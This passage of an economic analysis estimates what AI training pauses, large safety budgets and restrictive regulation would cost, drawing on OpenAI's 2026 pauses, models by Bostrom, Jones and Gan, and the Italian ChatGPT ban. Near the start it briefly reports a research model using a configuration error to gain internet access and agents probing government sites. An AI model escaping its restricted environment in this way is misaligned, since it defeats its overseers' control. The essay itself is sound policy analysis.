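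OpenAI has not put a price on the pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. It estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the computing it monitors, but that is a continuing safety expense that would remain after training resumed. The only dollar figure comes from Forlini, who reports that outside experts thought OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. That figure leaves out the lost training time.

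In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, but it gives no cost either. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause training again as other problems emerge.

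The delay formula gives an upper limit for the cost of a two-week pause. If the whole industry stopped and never made up the time, and G were 1 percent, the cost would be 0.04 percent of a year's output, or about $12 billion for the United States. One company's pause costs society much less, because its customers keep the products they have and its rivals keep training. Most of the loss falls on the company itself. Multiplying that loss by 130 would not give the cost of a five-year pause, because a company can make up two lost weeks but might lose its researchers and investors over five years.

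The September pause also produced something useful. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Fixing the flaw is equally valuable whether or not transformative AI arrives, so it counts towards the pause's salvage value.

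### Whether a pause would save wasted investment

If transformative AI isn't coming, some of the money now going into data centres is being wasted, and a pause might prevent part of that waste. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend about $650 billion that year. Five years at the higher rate would come to $3.25 trillion. To offset a $1.5 trillion cost to the United States, a pause would have to prevent wasted spending equal to nearly half of that total.

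Much of the equipment would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. In the ordinary-growth version, AI keeps improving and people keep paying for it, so a data centre built in the hope of superintelligence can run ordinary AI, though perhaps at lower prices than its owners expected. A large part of the equipment would stand idle only in the stall version, where a pause costs little anyway. To save the money spent on data centres, a pause would also have to come before construction, because stopping training does not recover the cost of a finished building.

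A pause would prevent wasted investment only if investors cancelled their projects rather than postponed them. If they expect the ban to end after five years, they may keep building in preparation, or waste the money later. A pause might even prolong the waste, because the most convincing evidence that transformative AI isn't coming would be a series of disappointing new models, and nobody would build those under a training ban.

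Companies increasingly borrow for these projects. In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged about $27 billion of outside financing for a single data centre in Louisiana. Debt spreads the losses from a useless data centre to lenders, and through them to people who never chose to invest in AI, though it does not change how much labour, power and material the data centre consumes. A pause before most of the borrowing could prevent some of that harm, but a later one could itself cause defaults by cutting the revenue that borrowers were counting on.

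If a quarter of the $3.25 trillion depends on the expectation of transformative AI, half of that quarter has no other use, and a pause cancels half of the part with no other use, the saving is about $200 billion, or 14 percent of the $1.5 trillion cost. These fractions are guesses, but a planner would need much more extreme ones to bring the net cost of a pause near zero. If AI's gains are as large as the Penn Wharton projection, a pause costs the United States over $5 trillion, which even cancelling every project would not offset.

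### The same pause when transformative AI goes well

In the benign-TAI scenario, a pause delays much larger benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh them in years of life. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today.

An average person, on his figures, has about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. After a successful launch of superintelligence, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, then launching now gives people more expected life than never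 launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching with never launching, which few people propose. To judge a shorter delay, such as five years, Bostrom uses a model in which everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch, while safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the drop in risk outweighs the deaths caused by the delay. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people die in that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay reduces the chance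 of survival by only about 1.25 points. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to about 19 percent. The gain and loss from waiting another year are then both about 2 points, so it is time to launch.

The table gives the best delay for several cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first without discounting and then with later years of life discounted by 3 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
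| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | launch now; launch now | launch now; never launch | launch now; never launch |
| 1% | launch now; launch now | launch now; 29.1 years | 14.3 years; 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months; 2.6 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years; 2.6 years | 3.9 years; 3.9 years | 4.6 years; 4.6 years |

Discounting matters most when safety work is slow. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for a now-or-never launch therefore drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Bostrom points out that discounting can instead favour an earlier launch if life afterwards is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner.

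These delays are compromises for a planner who does not know whether the benign or the dangerous scenario is real. A regret calculation treats the two separately. In the benign scenario the best delay is zero, so everything lost by waiting counts as regret. In Bostrom's model, about 12 percent of people die during a five-year delay, and each of them loses about 1,360 years. Averaged over everyone alive, that is about 160 years per person.

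The constant death rate makes this estimate too high. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die each day, or about 310 million over five years. That is just under 4 percent of the people now alive, a third of what the model implies. The average loss is then about 50 years per person. The same correction lengthens the optimal delays. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using today's death rate raises the optimal delay from 9.4 years to about 20. The true figure is somewhat lower because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

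The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it, because he thinks researchers can learn much more about safety from the finished system than from its predecessors. In one version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety work cuts risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI becomes available, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending about when the rate falls to 5 percent.

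A pause of that kind costs nothing in a no-TAI scenario where AGI never arrives, because nothing triggers it. The advantage is smaller in the ordinary-growth version, where AGI may still arrive. OpenAI paused in August, for example, because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the level of hacking ability at which its safety policy required a pause, a level the policy classed as critical. AI could cross such a threshold many times in a century without becoming transformative. Each crossing would cause a short delay, but that would still cost much less than a long pause that begins regardless of what AI can do.

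### Objections to counting only people alive today

The obvious objection is that extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so anyone who gives those generations weight should accept a long delay for even a small reduction in the risk. Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003. He cites it in the new paper but leaves the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future people, for later work, and he defends the calculation as deliberately partial. That is fair, but it means nobody can use the paper alone to decide how long to wait. The objection matters less for estimating the loss from a pause in the benign scenario. Humanity survives there with or without a pause, so counting future people adds the loss from a good future starting five years late. It adds far more to the loss from a catastrophe in the dangerous scenario.

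Another objection is that 1,400 years of life may not be worth 35 times as much as 40. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models the case where each extra year is worth less than the one before. With 3 percent discounting, life twice as good after the launch, and a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, this assumption raises the best delay modestly, from 6.7 to 8.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 4.4 years. Economists working on related models have found larger effects. Bostrom cites a 2024 paper by Charles Jones in which the best length of time to run a risky but productive AI depends strongly on how fast the value of extra consumption declines.

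Some people think that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but that living far beyond it adds little. On this "full cup" view, the main benefit of a launch mostly disappears, and the young have the most to lose from a bad launch because they have not yet had their seventy years, so the optimal delay becomes much longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* answers that old age looks unattractive today because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. It also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weak evidence about the value of a ninth or tenth century of life.

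The calculation also averages over people with conflicting interests. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while a healthy twenty-year-old could wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours the old and sick, and therefore an earlier launch. He thinks people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live. This omits many people's wish for humanity to continue after them. Someone with no interest in abstract future generations can still want their children to have children. Such a person would accept a longer delay than the model's optimal delay, even though the model is meant to represent the interests of people like them.

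Another objection is that a five-year pause could become a permanent ban, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists among the ways a pause could backfire. In the benign scenario, a permanent ban would deprive the average person of all 1,360 extra years. Even a one-in-ten chance of a ban would add well over 100 years per person to the expected loss, more than the loss from the five-year delay itself. The paper also describes a failure in which chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and AI advances explosively when it ends. In the no-TAI and benign scenarios, this catching up would reduce the loss from a pause by shortening the effective delay, but in the dangerous scenario it could make the technology harder to control.

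### Where a pause costs most

A planner can compare the two scenarios in years of output by valuing a year of life at one year's output per person, which is low by the standards of American safety regulation. At today's death rate, the five-year pause in the benign scenario then costs about 50 years of output in lost life alone. In the no-TAI scenario, the cost ranges from 3 percent of one year's output to a little over three years' output.

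A pause still costs more in the benign scenario if the planner rejects the 1,400-year lifespan and counts only income. If transformative AI eventually made output ten times as large, G would be 900 percent and a five-year delay would cost 45 years of output at the old level. Extra income is worth less to people who are already rich, but correcting for that doesn't close the gap. On the common assumption that each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, a tenfold rise is worth about 230 times as much as a 1 percent rise, so delaying it by five years is about 230 times as bad.

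The ranking can change for a planner who discounts heavily and leaves out the income gains from transformative AI. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the life lost in the benign scenario is worth only about 1.1 years of output. If the planner also believed that ordinary AI would add a full point to growth until 2100, and that a pause would delay all of it, the discounted cost in the no-TAI scenario would be about 1.3 years of output. That combination is odd, because it counts income in the no-TAI scenario and ignores it in the benign one. A government that looks only twenty years ahead is a more realistic exception. If benign transformative AI would arrive in year thirty, the two scenarios look alike over those twenty years, and the government would count only the ordinary gains that a pause delays.

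## Estimating what large safety spending costs

A large safety programme uses money, skilled people and computing power that society could have put to other uses. The cost of each is the value of its best alternative use. For money, this is roughly the sum spent. For people and computing power, it can be more than the programme pays, because a researcher who moves to safety work stops improving products that benefit many people besides the employer.

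### What developers spend now

Public figures on safety budgets are patchy. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one funding round in 2025. AI companies probably spend more, but the best evidence on their spending is about compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on.

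In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs. But compute is an imperfect measure of effort because, as Anthropic cautions, safety research often needs much less of it than training frontier models does (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

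Converting the 6 percent into dollars requires the company's total compute spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts this at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Only part of that goes to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown for an AI company, with 64 percent of compute going to capabilities research and 4 percent to other research, such as safety. That makes safety about 6 percent of research compute, which matches Anthropic's figure. If Anthropic's own breakdown is similar, its safety research uses about $1.6 billion of compute a year, or 0.005 percent of American GDP.

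Proposals for heavy spending go far beyond this. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies devote at least 25 percent of all their compute to published safety research. The LessWrong user ptd (2026) reaches the same figure in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* by analogy with nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. At Anthropic, a quarter of all compute would cost about $10 billion a year, six times the present estimate. A quarter of the $650 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 would be about $160 billion, or half a percent of American GDP.

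Larsen and Dean's own proposal is closer to a partial pause than to a spending programme. In their example, capability research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent, while other research rises from only 4 percent to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

### People and compute at their best alternative use

Money alone cannot expand safety research very quickly. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety. If each researcher cost $1 million a year including compute, a programme spending 1 percent of American GDP would need 300,000 researchers. It would have to recruit from medicine, chip design and capability research, or spend most of its budget on compute. AI could do some of the work; IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about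 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that trend continues, safety research will be limited less by the number of researchers and more by compute.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula that can help estimate how much moving resources from capability research to safety would slow AI progress. In the formula, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so each input is less useful without the other. Moving a tenth of the researchers to safety slows progress by 5.6 percent, and moving a tenth of the compute slows it by 4.6 percent. Moving a tenth of both slows it by 10 percent, which would leave AI a year behind after ten years.

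A one-year delay would cost the United States up to $1.1 trillion, based on the delay formula used for pauses and the Penn Wharton estimate that AI eventually adds 3.7 percent to output. That is probably far more than the salaries and compute involved. A planner should count either the lost progress or the market price of the labor and compute, since adding them would count much of the cost twice.

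Safety researchers could also take compute from customers, who would then lose services now instead of better models later. The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this choice during a takeoff, a short period in which AI speeds up its own development. The better source depends on how much finishing the takeoff would improve services. If the improvement is large enough, safety compute should come from customers, because taking it from capability research delays the improvement. A no-TAI scenario has no such improvement to delay, so the same reasoning makes capability research a better source than it would be in a takeoff.

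### Jones's argument for spending a large share of GDP

The best-known estimate of how much a country should spend on AI safety comes from the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which begins with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans faced a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death and gave up about 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones gives this comparison little weight because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount.

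The main argument uses the value that American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading that sum over the period would take 5 to 10 percent of income a year. The justified spending is lower than this because spending removes only part of the risk.

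Jones builds a model to work out by how much. Its central equation, where s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, so a value of $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8 percent, so Jones suggests spending at least about that share of GDP.

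The full model assumes that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time if nobody spends anything on preventing it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share would be 5.9 percent if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if people gave some weight to future generations. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs.

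In 33 percent of the runs, the best amount was zero. Jones's approximate condition for spending nothing is

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what removing all the removable risk would be worth, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. It would not be if the original risk were 0.1 percent, or if spending were five times less effective.

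### Why the baseline figure looks too high

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the model's own valuation of a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, so preventing one death costs about $40 million, four times the model's valuation.

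The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but counts the sacrifice from ten years of spending as if it lasted one year. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the equations as dividing the value of life by ten. The best share of GDP to spend would then be 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent, 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent, and zero for any risk below about 2.4 percent. Most of the simulations, which assume a risk of 2 percent or less, would also give zero.

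The argument for large spending still holds for people who think the danger is much greater than 1 percent, and many do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Anyone who accepts those numbers can still justify spending 8 to 16 percent of GDP if the spending is as effective as Jones assumes. There is little evidence about how effective it would be, since nobody has spent close to that much on AI safety.

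Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They compare human welfare across scenarios in which transformative AI takes over decision-making, with outcomes ranging from abundance for everyone to extinction. A planner acting for humanity would pay heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and would often prefer not to build the technology at all if that risk cannot fall to zero. This preference reverses only if extra consumption can keep adding to a person's well-being without limit, since a rich enough future could then outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

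In their analysis, "no TAI" is a policy that the planner chooses. In the no-TAI scenario, transformative AI would not have arrived under any policy, so spending to prevent its dangers averts no harm from it. Jones's approach can account for this by lowering the risk. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if transformative AI arrives, and there is a 50 percent chance that it does. The overall risk is then 5 percent, and optimal spending in the corrected model falls from 15.8 to 8.3 percent of GDP. Minimax regret does not weight scenarios by probability, so it counts the programme's full cost in the no-TAI scenario, minus the value of anything that proves useful there.

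| Spending each year | Cost over ten years, as a share of one year's output | Cost to the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% of GDP | 5% | $1.5 trillion |
| 1% | 10% | $3 trillion |
| 8.1%, the average in Jones's simulations | 81% | $24 trillion |
| 15.8%, Jones's baseline | 158% | $47 trillion |

The central estimate for a five-year pause was 20 percent of one year's output. A decade of safety spending at 1 percent of GDP would cost half as much as that pause, and a decade at Jones's baseline would cost about eight times as much as the pause. The danger in Jones's model comes at a fixed date, but in a no-TAI scenario the government would get no signal that transformative AI was never coming, so the programme might run for more than a decade. If the government renewed a 1 percent programme until 2100, the total would reach 74 percent of one year's output, even ignoring economic growth.

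### Gan's price in lost services

A second paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), measures the cost of safety by the AI services that customers go without. It models an 18-month takeoff, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The model's 75 percent probability of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

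A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Whether this is possible depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan's central estimate, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, is that a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. If productivity is below 57 percent of that estimate, no policy can meet both limits.

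In Gan's solution, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for a time, then follows its original development path with a delay. Because total compute keeps growing during the delay, that path takes a smaller share of it. After a year's wait, capability research needs an eighth of all compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety or for customers.

In the more cautious policy, safety research gets all the compute for a year and all the spare compute after that. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Both promises hold as long as productivity is at least 69 percent of the central value, and at that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. A regulator who can rule out productivity below the central value can choose a policy that gives safety research all the compute for only 7.5 months. After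 that, capability research gets 21 percent, safety 40 percent and customers 39 percent. Customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year service value under this policy, and the risk is also 8 percent.

These losses look small only because services improve so quickly in a takeoff. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two years, so customers who go without service for those two years lose only 7 percent of the five-year total. If the value of services stayed constant instead, customers would lose half of the five-year total by going thirty months without service, and about 15 percent under the cheaper policy.

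That would still be a fraction of AI's value, not of GDP. If AI added 1 percent to output every year, losing half of five years' services would cost 2.5 percent of one year's output, or $750 billion for the United States. The cheaper policy would cost about $220 billion. So a no-TAI scenario makes Gan's policies several times more expensive relative to the services lost, but because those services are worth so much less, the policies still cost well below a five-year pause or Jones's baseline. In the stall version, the policy may cost nothing, since it begins only once AI can fully automate software engineering.

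Diminishing returns are the part of Gan's model most likely to hold without a takeoff. Gan assumes that raising safety research's share of compute from 5 percent to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, makes researchers learn only 2.74 times as fast. The exact number is a guess, but if the pattern is right, a programme's later billions buy much less research progress than its first ones, while adding almost as much regret in a no-TAI scenario.

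### What safety work is worth if no transformative AI arrives

If a programme costs $100 billion and produces $40 billion of benefits in a no-TAI scenario, its salvage value is $40 billion and its regret cost is $60 billion. Salvage value includes only benefits that lighter preparation would not have produced. For instance, companies would do a lot of security work anyway because their customers insist on it.

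Security work probably has the highest salvage value, because fixing a software flaw protects people however far AI develops. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits defenders using Claude with finding more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a service that looks for flaws in open-source software, along with research on proving mathematically that programs do what they should. But finding flaws is worth much less if maintainers can't keep up with the repairs.

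Some safety work already has paying customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a misuse-detection system that Anthropic developed with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, healthcare and telecoms. It lets companies keep their data in cloud storage they control while watching for stolen credentials and other abuse. Businesses also have a use for reliability testing and monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A business that lets agents handle payments or patient records would want a similar check in any scenario where AI agents are common.

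Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to value. It could help engineers find out why a model fails or whether it relies on something it shouldn't, and scientific understanding of AI has some worth in itself. But ordinary testing often catches the same faults more cheaply, and some findings will become obsolete when the models they describe do.

Work specific to superintelligence keeps the least value in these scenarios, because methods for controlling a system that could outwit every human institution have no use if nobody builds one. Some of this work would still be useful in the ordinary-growth version, where AI may surpass experts in many fields and people will need ways to check answers they could not have produced themselves.

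Nobody seems to have measured how much value each kind of safety work would keep without transformative AI. As a starting point, a planner might assume that security work would still be worth three quarters of its cost, testing and monitoring 60 percent, interpretability a third and superintelligence work a tenth. A budget split equally among the four would then be worth about 45 percent of its cost, and a programme costing 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would have a regret cost of 5.5 percent of one year's output instead of 10 percent. A larger programme would probably keep a smaller share of its value, because it would fund the most useful security work first and then projects that make sense only if superintelligence is coming.

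### Two precedents

Even after 2100, it may be hard to say how much of the money was wasted. In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that American organisations would spend about $100 billion on repairs, roughly 1 percent of one year's GDP. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People would have seen the same result whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or the danger had been small all along.

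The economist John Quiggin has argued that much of the spending on Y2K repairs was unnecessary, since countries and small firms that did little to prepare had few problems either. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries and firms relied less on old computers and benefited from fixes that software suppliers had already made. The work also had benefits beyond preventing Y2K failures. Firms replaced ageing systems and made emergency plans, some of which helped New York businesses recover after the attacks of September 2001. Engineers had an advantage over AI safety researchers because they could test for the failure by setting a computer's clock forward.

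In the second case, the alarm was false. In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. The pandemic never came, even in countries that had not vaccinated anyone. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, for every 100,000 people who received it. The government stopped the programme in December, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job soon afterwards.

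Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. Officials could have stockpiled doses and started vaccinating only if the virus spread. An AI safety programme could similarly pay for research and monitoring tools now but impose the most disruptive measures only once AI crossed a dangerous threshold.

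A false alarm about transformative AI would make people less willing to listen to the next warning. That distrust could be disastrous if the technology came in 2050 after a panic in the 2030s, but the harm would count under the dangerous-TAI scenario. In a no-TAI scenario, the next warning would be about something else, such as a pandemic or an attack using ordinary AI. The loss of trust therefore adds to the regret cost of heavy spending, though nobody has a good way to quantify it.

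## Estimating what restrictive regulation costs

A pause ends on a set date and a safety programme needs a new budget every year, but a law usually stays in force until someone repeals it. In a no-TAI scenario, a fairly mild rule can therefore cost more than a short pause.

Compliance is the easiest cost to measure. An analyst adds up what firms spend on the staff time, audits and legal advice that a rule requires. Products that firms never launch are harder to count. Economists either ask developers what they abandoned or compare launches before and after a law, ideally alongside a similar market that the law didn't reach. Rules can also keep out new firms, which leaves established ones with less competition. To value that loss, economists need a model of what customers would have paid for the missing products. The remaining cost comes from rules that are no longer needed, and it depends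 on how long politicians leave them in place.

If F is the one-off cost of adapting to a rule, c the yearly cost afterwards and N the number of years until repeal, then

total cost = F + c × N

A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality-management system for AI would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. At that rate, total maintenance costs would exceed the set-up cost within five years and reach €5.3 million by 2100, 16 times the higher set-up figure.

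The losses from missing products also recur each year. In the Penn Wharton projection, the gain from AI reaches 3.7 percent of output by 2075. Suppose rules permanently block a tenth of that gain. The accumulated loss would exceed the cost of a one-year pause by about 2050, and by 2100 it would reach about 20 percent of one year's output, roughly the cost of a five-year pause. Discounting lowers the cost of the rules relative to a pause, because more of their cost falls late in the century.

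### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT is the closest thing to an experiment in restricting AI. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off Italian users until 28 April. Few people had expected the ban, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people in other countries before and after it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracked more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Their replacement paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no such drop. It covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compares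 the four working days before the ban with the four after it began. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they resolved slightly fewer routine issues. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce any output in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer spent time fixing the chatbot's mistakes.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period than the four-day study. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, by 6.4 percent. Programmers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 percent more. Novices benefited most from ChatGPT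 in their coding, which contradicts the four-day result. The longer study is a better guide to a lasting ban, but both studies count activity on public projects, which may not reflect the value of the work.

If programmers produce 2 percent of a country's output and a ban reduces their work by 6.4 percent, the country loses roughly 0.13 percent of its output each year. A ban lasting until 2100 would cost about 9.5 percent of one year's output in total, even if AI never became more useful than it was in 2023.

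Share prices suggest a much larger effect. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in Europe by industry, size and profitability. During the ban, shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, did about 9 percent worse than expected from the comparison. Shares of small and new firms did about 7 percent worse than those of large and old ones. The exposed firms' shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned.

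A month without a chatbot can't explain a 9 percent loss. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared that Italy or the EU would restrict AI for years, which is the explanation Bertomeu and colleagues suggest for the lack of a recovery. The ban had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole. It may have mostly moved value from small challengers to large incumbents, and a planner should not count such a transfer as a loss to society. The abstract of the published version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), reports effects on financial analysts instead of the 9 percent gap. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and accuracy fell.

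The Italian evidence probably understates the cost of a lasting ban on AI in general. Programmers could get around the block with a virtual private network, and they still had the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard as an alternative, although Bertomeu and colleagues report that Google did not launch it in Europe until July. Most importantly, the AI that Italy blocked in 2023 was far weaker than today's. On the other hand, a sudden ban interrupts work already planned around a tool. Under a lasting rule announced in advance, people would have time to find substitutes, so the disruption would fade even as the losses from missing better AI grew.

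### Apps after Europe's privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives better evidence on products that developers never launch. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of apps left the store when the law took effect, and new app launches fell by 47 percent.

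Some of the missing apps would probably have succeeded, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues include this uncertainty in a model of the app market, where developers launch an app only if they expect it to earn back its cost. They estimate that in the long run the law reduces consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent.

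The study had no unregulated market for comparison, and a reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused much of the decline. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps, and its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store stayed level when the law took effect. The reply also points out that Europe provided less than 18 percent of Google Play's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to remove a third of the world's apps.

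These objections seriously weaken the one-third figure. They also weaken the 32 percent figure, because the model attributes the whole fall in launches to the law. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers is harder to dismiss. One in seven said they withdrew an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares may be higher. A planner could reasonably conclude that the law kept many products off the market, though probably far fewer than half.

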